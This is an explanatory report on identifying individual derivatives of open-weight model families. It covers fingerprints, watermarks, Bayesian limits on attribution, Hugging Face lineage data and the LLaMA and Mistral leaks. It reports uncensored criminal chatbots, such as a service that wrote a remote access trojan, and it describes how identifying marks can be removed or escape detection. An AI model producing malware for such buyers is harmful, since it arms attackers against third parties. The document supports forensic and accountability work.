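# Identifying Individual Derivatives in AI Model Families: Shared Fingerprints, Unique Identifiers and the Limits of Attribution

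## Model families, fingerprints and what attribution can mean

Model attribution means establishing which AI model produced an output or runs behind a service, and who is responsible for it. This is hardest with open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, alter and share. The published model is called the base model, and the models people make by changing it are its derivatives. A model family consists of the base model and all its direct and indirect derivatives. Several methods can recognise a family by a fingerprint, a measurable feature that persists when someone alters the model. Identifying one derivative within a family is a separate and less developed task.

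In a case from August 2026, the security firm Sophos found Luciferus, an AI subscription service, for sale on a hacking forum. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos asked the service for a simple remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer, and received source code with an explanation in Russian. The seller advertised the model as proprietary, but Sophos could not verify this. It assessed with low confidence that the service runs on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

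If the assessment is right, the model could still be any of Qwen's thousands of published derivatives, or one the seller made in private. The forum advertisement also offers buyers a model trained on their own data, so several models may share the one name. The lack of safeguards does not narrow the search much either. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform hosted more than 6,500 models, from all families, with tags marking their safety filters as removed.

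### How one model becomes many

A model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. To produce text, a computer turns the words so far into numbers, combines them with the weights in layer after layer, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Anyone who has the weights file can run or change the model. The common ways of making a new model from an old one differ in how much of the old model's weights they preserve.

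Fine-tuning starts with all of a parent model's weights and continues training them on new examples, such as medical questions or malware. The resulting child model has the same architecture (the number and arrangement of the weights), and its weights usually have values close to the parent's.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by leaving the parent's weights unchanged and training a small add-on, called an adapter. *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds* (2025) gives the change to a d × d weight matrix as ΔW = AB, where A is d × r, B is r × d, and r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, an adapter with r = 16 needs only 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the total. The maker can publish the adapter as a separate file, leaving the parent's weights unchanged, or merge it permanently into them, W_merged = W_base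 + ΔW. Merging produces a child that is the same size as the parent but has slightly different weights.

Merging combines the weights of several models into one. *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest version as a weighted average. More elaborate methods combine the changes made to each model's weights. TIES, for example, discards the small changes and resolves conflicts of sign before combining the rest. Since a merged model has more than one parent, the family's lineage, the record of which model came from which, is no longer a simple tree.

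Pruning and quantization make a model smaller. Pruning removes some weights or sets them to zero, and the remaining weights keep the parent's values unless the developer retrains them. Quantization keeps all the parent's weights but rounds them to a lower precision, for instance from 16 bits to 4.

Distillation is the exception because the maker trains a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs without copying the teacher's weights. The student is therefore not a derivative of the teacher in the sense used here, although it may be a derivative of another model. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made one of its distilled models by training one of Meta's Llama models on the outputs of its larger model, R1. The distilled model's weights come from Llama, so it belongs to the Llama family.

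Makers often apply these methods one after another. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models tend to go through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across jurisdictions, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for harm.

An operator can also change a service's behaviour without changing the weights, simply by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025) attributed one criminal chatbot with high confidence to Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Simonovich thought that a system prompt defined the chatbot's malicious behaviour and that fine-tuning had "likely" added to it. If the model was not fine-tuned, its weights are the same ones Mistral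 released to everybody, and there is no derivative to identify.

### Five levels of attribution

An investigator who asks where a harmful output came from may want any of five answers, and evidence that establishes one is seldom enough to establish the next.

| Level | Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Family | From which base model does this model descend? | A fingerprint that derivatives inherit; a comparison of weights |
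| Checkpoint | Which exact set of weights produced the output? | A hash of the weights file; saved training states; a verifiable record tying the output to a model version |
| Distributed copy | Whose copy of those weights was it? | A different mark in each copy, with a list of recipients; transfer logs |
| Operator | Who ran the model? | Hosting contracts, payments, access keys, a provider's account logs |
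| End user | Who asked for the output? | Prompts, chat histories, billing records, traces on a device |

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model's weights. The question "Which derivative?" is about checkpoints, and a derivative has several if its maker saves or publishes several versions. If the file is available, its hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file, can be compared with the hashes of published models. In practice two different files never share a hash, so a match identifies the checkpoint. Hashes can't show how similar two models are, because changing one weight produces an entirely different code.

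A hash also cannot distinguish between two recipients of the same file. To tell them apart, the distributor must have given each copy its own identifying mark, called a copy identifier, before handing the copies out, or must have kept other records. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model which an employee of an early-access partner had made public. Tracing the leak to one partner is a copy-level finding, which is more specific than the family-level finding that the model is Mistral's. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue et al., 2025) cites the leak as a reason to protect model ownership.

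The last two levels concern people, and ordinary investigative records are more useful for them than anything in the weights. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, catalogued the traces that AI systems leave at each stage of development and use, then judged whether forensic methods exist to analyse them. They found that established techniques suffice for a user's interactions and intent, but that investigators need new techniques to determine whether a model is the product of theft, even when they have the base model, checkpoints and training records. The people may therefore be easier to identify than the model, if somebody kept the records and the investigator can get them.

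Investigators can also find an operator without knowing anything about the derivative. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting a distinctive string, such as an invented reference code, in material that a suspect AI agent will read. The company hosting the agent's model then searches its logs for that string within a narrow time window to identify the account. The method also works for open models served by a hosting company, but not for operators who run a model on their own machines, which open weights allow.

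Sorted in this way, the Luciferus findings look limited. Sophos had a low-confidence answer on the family and knew the seller only by a forum pseudonym. It knew the end user in its test because it had typed the request itself. It did not identify the checkpoint or the copy.

How much an investigator can learn about a model depends heavily on access. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights, while black-box access only lets them send inputs and read outputs, like anyone who subscribes to a criminal chatbot. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) add a middle level, grey-box access, which provides logs and configuration but no weights. They argue that conclusions weaken as access narrows, and that the developer usually holds the most telling evidence, which the party that first notices the harm can't get.

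Identifying a specific checkpoint through black-box access is also difficult because the operator may replace the model between the incident and the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify "model version attestation" as a missing tool. It would provide a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration and context that produced it. Without such a link, which a criminal operator has no reason to provide, the investigator has to assume that the model answering today is the one that caused the damage.

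### Fingerprints and watermarks

An intrinsic fingerprint, one of two kinds, arises from ordinary training without anyone intending it. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, derived one from the way models refuse dangerous requests. They fed a model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averaged its internal activity for each set, and took the difference. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space, which they compared between models on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Quantized derivatives scored between 0.97 and 0.99 against their base models and merged ones between 0.67 and 0.79, while independently trained models scored close to zero against one another. Pruning weakened the match more, and a pruned Llama derivative scored only about 0.3 against other members of its family. The method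 needs white-box access and identifies only the family a model belongs to.

An embedded fingerprint is one that someone adds to a model deliberately, usually as a trigger and a response. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model to answer "heron" whenever it is given the meaningless phrase "violet anvil 7731", and leave its behaviour otherwise unchanged. Other models are unlikely to give that answer, so if a suspect service does, the developer has evidence that it runs the marked model or something made from it. This test needs only black-box access. Developers normally use several such pairs and count the share that still work. Other embedded fingerprints are patterns in the weights, which a tester must inspect directly.

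Developers have to embed a mark before release, since nobody can add one to copies already in other people's hands. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) lists this among the main limits of the approach. It is unclear how many open models carry a mark. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of the ten most downloaded language model families released in 2025, along with several image and video generators, and found no mention of provenance techniques, though a developer may mark a model without disclosing it.

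A text or image watermark is a statistical signal in what a model generates. In a common design for text, the software that picks each next word slightly favours words on a secret list, so a detector with the key finds more of them than chance would produce. The signal helps to show that a passage came from a watermarked generator, but it does not generally establish whether a suspect service descends from a protected model. It is also fragile in open models. Casper and colleagues point out that users can switch the watermark off if it depends on the word-picking software and not on the weights.

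Papers use "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. The survey by Xu and colleagues uses "fingerprinting" for both intrinsic and embedded methods. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for intrinsic methods and calls embedding "watermarking". In a footnote to *Fingerprint Vector*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their trigger-and-response method is strictly a watermark, but they call it a fingerprint because recent papers treat the terms as interchangeable. Here, "fingerprint" means a feature of the model, intrinsic or embedded, and "watermark" means a signal in generated text or images, even where a cited paper uses different terms.

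### The ownership problem that fingerprints were built for

Most of this work began as copyright protection. After a company spends heavily on a model, someone may steal it, or slightly alter an open release and republish it under another name in breach of the licence. In 2024 the Llama3-V team released a model derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution, and withdrew it after public scrutiny.

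Shao and colleagues define an ideal audit as one that, given a suspicious model M_s and a source model M_o, returns 1 if M_s derives from M_o and 0 otherwise. Since a thief will probably alter the model, a good fingerprint has to survive fine-tuning, compression and merging, and the more derivatives it survives in, the better. Shao and colleagues also ask for "uniqueness", by which they mean that a fingerprint should be distinctive to a lineage and should not match independently developed models. A fingerprint can meet this requirement and still match two siblings derived from M_o, and an audit that returns 1 for both is correct.

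Some developers also want derivatives to share a fingerprint because a company may build many products from one base model, and marking each one separately takes computing time. *Fingerprint Vector* avoids fine-tuning a fingerprint into each product. The developer fine-tunes it into the base model once, subtracts the original weights to isolate the change, τ = θ_marked − θ, and adds τ, suitably scaled, to every compatible derivative. All the products end up with the same triggers and responses.

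In an ownership dispute, the suspect model is already known, usually along with its publisher, and only its ancestry is in question. Shao and colleagues say explicitly that finding the suspicious model lies outside the audit. An investigation of misuse often starts with a harmful output and perhaps a good guess at the family, but no suspect model. If every member of the family carries the same fingerprint, a match cannot by itself favour one member over another.

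## Why a mark shared by a whole family cannot single out one member

A fingerprint match is evidence about the ancestry of the model a suspect service runs. An investigator can use probability theory to calculate how much the match should change their view of which derivative that model is.

Forensic scientists measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Let A and B be two derivatives of the same base model, and let F be the finding that the service shows the family's mark. Bayes' rule then gives:

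P(A | F) / P(B | F) = [P(F | A) / P(F | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left-hand side is the odds between A and B after the test, the middle bracket is the likelihood ratio, and the last bracket is the odds before the test. If every family member shows the mark with the same probability s, the likelihood ratio is s/s = 1 and the odds do not change. An investigator who thought A was thirty times as likely as B, perhaps because A's maker advertises on the same forum, should still think so after the match. Testing more triggers does not help if every member inherits all of them, because the product of their likelihood ratios is still 1.

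Suppose a family has 1,000 derivatives. The investigator begins with even odds that the service runs one of them and has no favourite, so each starts at 0.05%. The mark appears in 95% of tests on family members and in one in a million tests on other models. After a match, the probability that the service runs a member of the family is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.000001),

which is more than 99.999%. The 1,000 members share this equally, at 0.1% each. The match has doubled every member's probability at the expense of outsiders, and has done nothing to separate the members.

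Near-certainty about the family also requires that the mark be rare in unrelated models. *AttnDiff* (2026), which fingerprints models by their attention patterns, tested 36 derivatives of Llama 2 and 33 unrelated models. At one threshold it identified all 36 derivatives with a precision of 0.818, which implies eight false alarms among the unrelated models. A match at that threshold is therefore about four times as likely for a derivative as for an unrelated model, enough to raise even odds to 80%. Because the experiment treated all 36 derivatives as one class, even a perfect score would not have shown that the method can tell any two of them apart.

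Forensic geneticists have faced the same problem for decades. A man inherits his Y chromosome from his father almost unchanged, so a Y-chromosome profile from a crime scene often fits his father and brothers too. Caliebe, Zandstra and colleagues (2025), in *A novel mathematical framework for pedigree-based calculation of Y-STR match probabilities*, write that such a match cannot identify the suspect as the source with sufficient certainty unless non-genetic evidence excludes his male relatives. According to *Interpretation of DNA data within the context of UK forensic science*, UK examiners include this limit in their hypothesis, asking whether the DNA came from the suspect "or a male from their paternal lineage". The equivalent for a model would be "this derivative or another with the same base model".

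Andersen and Balding (2021), in *Assessing the Forensic Value of DNA Evidence from Y Chromosomes and Mitogenomes*, see merit in giving jurors an estimate of how many people share a DNA profile. With a recent Y-chromosome test, that number is typically below ten. Thousands of models could share a popular base model's fingerprint, including private derivatives that nobody has counted.

### How many bits it takes to name a model

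Counting leads to the same conclusion. A series of m yes-or-no answers has 2^m possible outcomes, so it can distinguish at most 2^m models. Telling n models apart therefore takes at least log₂(n) answers, or bits. For 1,000 models that means 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. For the 1.86 million models in one analysis of Hugging Face, it means 21. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the platform's total at 2.9 million in July 2026, which would take 22.

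A yes-or-no family mark supplies at most one bit of information on average, and only when half the candidates carry it. Once the investigator knows the family, the mark supplies nothing more, because every remaining candidate carries it. Making the mark longer does not change this. A developer could embed a 128-bit serial number in a base model, but if every derivative inherited the same number, it would not help to tell them apart.

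Xu and Sheng used a refusal-based fingerprint to assign 76 derivatives to six base families without error. Each family contained nearly 13 derivatives on average, so a correct family label alone could not identify which one was being tested. Identifying one of the 76 derivatives takes about 6.2 bits of information, and the family label provides only about 2.6.

The bound also assumes that no answer is wrong. A yes-or-no answer that is wrong one time in ten carries only about 0.53 bits by Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, so identifying one of 1,000 models reliably would take at least 19 such answers.

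### Robustness against resolution

Model owners want a fingerprint that fine-tuning does not change, but such a fingerprint cannot distinguish between models fine-tuned from the same base. Let f be a measurement that gives the same value for a model and all its fine-tunes. If A and B are fine-tunes of one base model, then f(A) = f(base) = f(B). The problem remains even if fine-tuning changes the measurement slightly. If each fine-tune's value is within ε of the base model's, the values for A and B differ by at most 2ε, so a developer who reduces ε to make the fingerprint more robust also brings those values closer together.

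Measurements on real models fit this. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) applied four weight-based similarity measures to nine pairs, each a base model and its fine-tuned version, and every score fell between 0.997 and 1.000. The fine-tuned models ranged from official company releases with extensive further training to a Llama model trained on a tenth of one public instruction dataset. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) plotted how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and found very similar curves for OpenR1-Qwen-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, which different groups fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B for different purposes. Such similarity is good evidence that models share an ancestor, but it does little to identify a particular descendant.

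This limit applies to a single measurement, so an investigator can get round it by using two, one that stays stable across the family and one that changes with each new derivative. Write the base model's weights as θ and derivative A's weights as θ + u_A, where u_A is the change A's maker introduced. Since θ is usually much larger than u_A, comparing the full weights of two siblings mostly compares θ with itself. Subtracting θ leaves only the changes. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the changes from separate fine-tuning runs on one parent usually point in only weakly related directions. They therefore divide provenance work into two stages: detecting the family, then working out the structure inside it.

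*Who Built This Model?* includes a more sensitive measurement, which compares the main directions in the weight matrices instead of their overall size. On the same nine pairs, its scores ranged from 0.184 to 0.976. Two siblings that changed in different ways could still get the same score against their base model, because the score measures only how much each one changed. An investigator would have to compare the suspect directly with each candidate.

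The same images can also reveal both the base model and the style it was fine-tuned on. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two image generators on photographs and on anime, then analyzed the images using two sets of features. In features from a detector of AI-generated images, the base model explained 61% of the variation and the style 24%. In features from CLIP, a model that captures what a picture shows, the base model explained 24% and the style 57%. Used together, the features could identify an image as coming from "an anime fine-tune of this base", which is narrower than the family but still a group, because many people make anime fine-tunes.

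Genetics offers a way to quantify the trade-off. If a profile changes with probability μ at each parent-to-child step, two relatives g steps apart still match with probability about (1 − μ)^g. Andersen and Balding's likelihood ratio for the suspect against that relative is the inverse, 1/(1 − μ)^g. Brothers are two steps apart, so a profile that changes on average once in 70 generations gives a ratio of 1.03 between them, and one that changes once in 7.5 generations gives 1.33. Laboratories now also use markers that mutate much faster, which Caliebe and colleagues report distinguish 66% of pairs of brothers, leaving about a third that still match.

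The more sensitive measurement requires a reference for each candidate, and a derivative that its maker never published has none. Subtracting θ also requires the weights. Outputs alone give weaker evidence. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) uses "fingerprint resolution" for how finely a method can distinguish related models. Its classifier assigned 81% of texts to the right model when the eight candidates came from different families, where guessing would get 12.5%. Between pairs of Llama models, which share a developer but not always a base model, it got 61% to 72% right, where guessing would get 50%. If its errors fall evenly between the two models, one text gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.6 to 2.6. Many texts could add up to strong evidence if they came from the same model and the classifier's errors on them were independent.

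### Marks added before or after a branching

A signal unique to one derivative does not stay unique if others build on that derivative. If somebody fine-tunes A again and adds a change v, the new model's weights are θ + u_A + v, which still include A's change. If v is as large as u_A and points in an unrelated direction, the total change u_A + v has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with u_A, where 1 would mean the same direction. A's signal is then a fingerprint shared by A and the models derived from it.

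Deliberate marks follow the same pattern, so their timing matters. A mark that a developer adds to the base model before anyone copies it can reach every derivative, but one added later reaches only the derivatives made from the marked version. *Fingerprint Vector* (Xu et al.) treats this as a weakness because the owner has to go back and mark the earlier derivatives one by one. But a later mark helps an investigator because it separates derivatives of the marked version from the rest of the family. If 300 of 1,000 derivatives came from the unmarked release and 700 from the marked one, a match leaves 700 candidates.

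A missing mark is harder to interpret, because later training may have erased it. If the mark survives in 90% of the derivatives that should have it, its absence favours an unmarked branch over a marked one by 10 to 1.

*LineageMark* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the contributor at each stage adds a separate watermark to the model, and all of the watermarks should be verifiable in the final model. If every contributor did this, the watermarks would show the model's path down the family tree. But the recorded path would stop at the last contributor who cooperated, and a person preparing a model for crime has no reason to add a watermark.

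### Marks that survive unevenly

Real marks rarely survive equally well in every derivative, so the likelihood ratio between siblings is seldom exactly 1. Xu and colleagues added one trigger-and-response fingerprint to Llama 2 and to eight of its derivatives. Among the derivatives, all the triggers worked in Vicuna and 62.5% worked in Tulu. A randomly chosen trigger is therefore 1.6 times (1/0.625) as likely to work in Vicuna as in Tulu. If Vicuna had 999 siblings that all behaved like Tulu, seeing one such trigger work would raise the probability that the model is Vicuna from 0.1% to 0.16%.

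The published scores move in steps of 12.5 points, which suggests that there were eight triggers. If their results were independent, eight successes would favour Vicuna by a factor of 1.6^8, or about 43, and raise its probability to about 4%. But the same three triggers may fail in Tulu every time. If so, an investigator who had tested both models beforehand would know which three to try and could tell the two apart outright. However, the other seven models, including the base, all scored 87.5%, and a second fingerprint scored 100% in all nine, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. Further fine-tuning can also lower the scores.

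The mark can also survive so much better in some members than in others that a match nearly rules out part of the family. In tests on image generators, Chen and colleagues matched light descendants and merges to the right base model in 551 of 576 sets of pictures. For models fine-tuned heavily towards a visual style, they did so in 1 of 360. A match is therefore more than 300 times as likely for a typical light descendant as for a typical heavy one, but it does little to distinguish the light ones from one another.

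### Models with two parents

A merged model can belong to two families at once. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that even the more elaborate merging methods come close to averaging the parents' weights, so traces of both parents can survive. If two families have 1,000 members each and only 20 merges belong to both, finding both traces narrows the candidates from 1,000 to 20.

A match with one parent does not rule out a second, because the second parent's trace may be too faint to detect. A parent's trace is not always proportional to its share of the weights. When Chen and colleagues measured merges that took 25%, 50% and 75% of their weights from one parent, the merges' fingerprints lay only 14%, 29% and 47% of the way towards that parent.

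Developers usually merge models that share a base, so both parents carry the same family mark. Bin Adil and Aamir's scanner placed AlphaMonarch-7B, the product of a chain of merges, in the correct family but did not recognise it as a merge, because all its ancestors descend from Mistral's model. If two people average the same parents in the same proportions, they get the same weights, so no fingerprint can distinguish their models and only outside records can show whose model was involved.

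### Testing a thousand candidates

An investigator with a more discriminating test might check every sibling in turn. Suppose the test has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a model that isn't the source. Across 1,000 such siblings, it will wrongly flag about ten, and the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. If the true source is also on the list and the test always detects it, about eleven models will test positive. Without other evidence, each has roughly a one in eleven chance of being the source.

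*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) discusses this problem for candidate parents. The simplest remedy is to divide the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation below 5% among 1,000 candidates, each test may err only 0.005% of the time. Nikolić and colleagues use a less strict version of this correction. They first find the model whose answers agree most often with the suspect's, then check whether its lead over every other candidate is statistically significant. If two siblings agree with the suspect about equally often, the procedure does not identify either as the parent.

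Such a low error rate is hard to demonstrate. Bin Adil and Aamir, who consider a false accusation the worst failure of a lineage tool, recorded none in 107 comparisons. Andersen and Balding give an upper confidence limit of just under 3/n for an event not yet observed in n trials, so this result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2.8%. Supporting a rate of 0.005% would take about 60,000 independent comparisons without an error.

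Those comparisons would also have to include siblings. Bin Adil and Aamir left wrong parents from the right family out of their 107 because these models do share lineage with the suspect. When two candidates from one family score almost the same, their tool reports an unresolved tie. Both choices make sense in an ownership dispute. In a misuse case, however, siblings are the models most at risk of being wrongly blamed, and a family fingerprint will match nearly all of them even if it never matches a model outside the family.

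### What a family-level finding is still good for

On a platform with 2.9 million models, matching a model to a family of 1,000 narrows the listed candidates to those 1,000. Investigators can then check the upload dates, accounts and advertisements connected with them, while allowing that the model may be a private derivative that no platform lists.

Some decisions do not depend on which sibling was involved. If a licence binds every derivative of a base model, the base model's owner needs to show only that the suspect model descends from it. Nikolić and colleagues also describe an organisation that learns of a fault in a base model and must find which of its own systems derive from that model, so that it can withdraw, retrain or strengthen them. A wrong verdict could lead to a needless lawsuit or the loss of a sound model, so even these uses require a low false accusation rate.

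The match also gives investigators a developer to contact, who may have records that a fingerprint can't provide, such as a list of the partners who had early access. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that knowing which model was involved in a harm can inform the response, particularly for open-weight models, which circulate on channels ranging from Hugging Face to dark-web forums.

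## What public model hubs and past incidents show

Identifying a model's family leaves more uncertainty about which individual model it is when the family is large or poorly documented. Researchers have studied family size and documentation on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models, where uploaders can state which model theirs came from. Leaks and misuse cases show how specifically investigators were able to attribute a model and how they did it.

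### Family trees on Hugging Face

For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) downloaded the records of 1.86 million models through Hugging Face's API. The uploader of a derivative can tag it with its parent and the method used to make it, such as fine-tuning or quantization. Laufer and colleagues joined these declared links into family trees.

One tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models in five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two, both fine-tuned, have children of their own, so the remaining 128 models all descend from those two. If the maker of either one had marked it, the mark could have distinguished its descendants from the rest of the family. Many other trees are broad and shallow, with most derivatives made directly from the base model, but some models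 are nearly 40 generations removed from it.

Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 parent-child links from fine-tuning alone. About 21% of these children (40,922) also have a recorded grandparent, and about 6% (10,965) have a great-grandparent. The same links produce about 119.8 million sibling pairs. Each pair gives two models a sibling, so the average fine-tuned model has 2 × 119.8 million / 191,072, or about 1,250, fine-tuned siblings. Large families dominate this average, since a parent with 5,000 children contributes 5,000 models with 4,999 siblings each. A fine-tune of an obscure model may have no siblings, but the family of 1,000 assumed in the calculations above is realistic for popular models.

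The model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. Casper and colleagues list FLUX among the open models that researchers have highlighted as common tools for making deepfakes. An investigator who traced a deepfake to FLUX.1-dev would therefore have had more declared children to check than for any other model on the platform.

A brand name can cover more than one family. Laufer and colleagues treat releases of different sizes, such as Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, as separate base models with separate family trees. Sophos traced the Luciferus service only as far as "Qwen", a name that covers many such trees.

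Published descriptions are not much help in telling siblings apart. Laufer and colleagues compared the text of models' records, which covers details such as licence, language and task, and found that siblings' records are on average more alike than those of a parent and child. They think this is because developers of derivatives tend to make the same changes, such as narrowing a multilingual model to English.

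### Which derivatives people download

A count of uploads gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a model that thousands of people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) instead counted downloads, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads, which made up more than half of the platform's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of the downloads.

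Because the platform's records often omit how a model was made, Longpre and colleagues also hired annotators to look up the details in model descriptions, papers and code repositories. The annotators covered the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 in all, which account for about half of all downloads. In this sample, 21% of downloads went to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to models made by continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of general data) and 4% to quantized models.

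Longpre and colleagues also report that 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation. That may be an undercount, because their breakdown of second-round methods adds up to 16%. An investigator who assumes that a widely used derivative came directly from a base model will still usually be right. However, the 7% figure describes popular models, and less popular ones may have longer histories.

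Many people get models from intermediaries that repackage other developers' work, often by quantizing it. In the year to August 2025, three such groups accounted for over 22% of downloads of recently created models. Even if a model is traced to one of these repackaged checkpoints, anyone who downloaded that checkpoint could be the operator.

Download records could shorten that list. The rule of one download per user per day implies that Hugging Face can tell downloaders apart in its internal logs, at least within a day, although the public dataset contains only totals. Some developers also "gate" their models, requiring users to accept terms or share details such as an email address before downloading. Gated models account for only about 3.6% of downloads, and a list of downloaders does not include anyone they passed the file on to.

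### Gaps in the declared lineage

The family trees contain only the links that uploaders declared. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, measured how much is missing. They began with a January 2025 snapshot of 1,048,575 models. That is exactly the number of rows an Excel sheet can hold below its header, so the snapshot may be incomplete. They kept the 317,133 language models that had both a task label and a configuration file, which holds the technical settings needed to load a model, and looked for further information about each one.

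| Information | Models that have it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Type of architecture | 317,133 | 100% |
| Software library | 311,828 | 98.3% |
| Any text naming the starting model | about 296,400 | 93.5% |
| Method of derivation, found from keywords | 150,044 | 47.3% |
| Licence | 129,295 | 40.8% |

The 93.5% for starting models is misleading because software often fills in this field automatically with a location on the maker's own computer, such as a temporary folder, which doesn't identify the model to anyone else. When Ajibode and colleagues kept only the entries that matched a public model in their dataset, 150,951 parent-child pairs remained. A merged model can appear in several pairs, so at most 48% of the models have a parent that an outsider can check.

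The share is probably lower across the whole platform, because the study left out models without a task label or configuration file. Laufer and colleagues' dataset, which covers models of every kind, has one declared fine-tuning link for every ten models. A model without a declared parent could be a base model or a derivative whose maker did not name the parent.

Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers to predict some of the missing information from a model's tags and the names of its settings. This can work because some changes leave traces. For example, quantized models usually gain a setting for the number of bits. With these predictions, they could state the method of derivation for 131,788 family lines, up from 31,795.

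The classifiers predict how a model was made, not which model it came from. A label such as "fine-tuned" also applies to thousands of sibling models. The settings in a model's configuration file help little more, because a child model keeps on average 98.2% of its parent's setting names, and in 31.4% of parent-child pairs the names are identical.

Licences are another clue to ancestry that can disappear. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 parent-child pairs of models and found that 15%, about 48,000, had different ones. Most of the changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it forbids certain uses. Makers of Gemma derivatives who chose a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has those terms. Such a change may breach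 the parent's licence, and it removes a name that would have pointed to the family.

Derivatives also tend to have less documentation than their parent models. About two-thirds of all models have a model card, a page where makers describe the model and its uses. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that indicates automatic generation.

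Even a complete set of declarations would depend on the honesty of uploaders, who can name the wrong parent or none. A parent tag also identifies only the parent model's page, where the developer may have posted several versions over time. Private derivatives have no page, and these records don't connect a model to the services that run it. Researchers can recover some undeclared links by comparing weights, but only for models whose weights they can get.

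### What developers disclose about marking their models

The missing records would matter less if developers put identifying marks in their models. The review by Casper and colleagues mentioned earlier found no reference to provenance techniques in the technical reports or model cards of 16 models and model families. Ten were the most downloaded 2025 releases from the ten organisations with the most downloads, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The other six were image and video generators, chosen because researchers had linked such models to deepfakes.

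The documents for six of the ten language models did describe some selection of training data for safety. Casper and colleagues give three possible reasons why the documents don't mention provenance techniques: developers may not use them, developers may use them without reporting it, or effective techniques may not yet exist.

Developers also have a reason to keep a mark secret, because someone who knows about it can try to remove it. At least one company, Mistral, has distributed a marked model without announcing the mark in a public release document. Its chief executive mentioned the mark in 2024 while confirming that the model had leaked.

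### The LLaMA leak of 2023

In early 2023 Meta released its LLaMA language models only to approved researchers. Within days, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a way of sharing large files between many computers.

Investigators could easily identify the leaked checkpoint because they had the files. The Verge reported that researcher Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked model with Meta's official version and confirmed that they matched. Meta would not discuss the leak's origin, although the managing director of Meta AI said that some people had tried to get around the approval process.

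The torrent also contained evidence about whose copy it was. An AI researcher known online as shawwn found a working download link among the files and took it to be the one Meta had sent to the leaker, who had included it by accident. Shawwn thought Meta had probably generated a separate link for each approved person and could find the leaker by checking its list. This was a guess about Meta's procedures, and there is no public evidence that Meta identified anyone.

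Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* instead reports that the leaked model contained a unique code designed to catch leakers. Shawwn's account is more specific and comes from someone who used the link. Di Ferrante's comparison also counts against a code in the weights, provided he compared complete files, because a personal code would have made the leaker's copy differ from the official one. The evidence that could identify an individual copy was therefore probably a distribution record and not a fingerprint.

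A link of this kind can help trace the original leak but not later misuse. Shawwn used the link to download LLaMA directly from Meta and told others about it, so Meta's logs could show many people's downloads under one person's link. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Shawwn then put a copy of the model on another server and estimated that thousands of people downloaded it from there.

### The Mistral leak of 2024

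Around 28 January 2024, an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Users suspected it came from Mistral because its page specified the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and some read the name as "Mistral quantized". The prompt format was weak evidence, since any developer can copy it.

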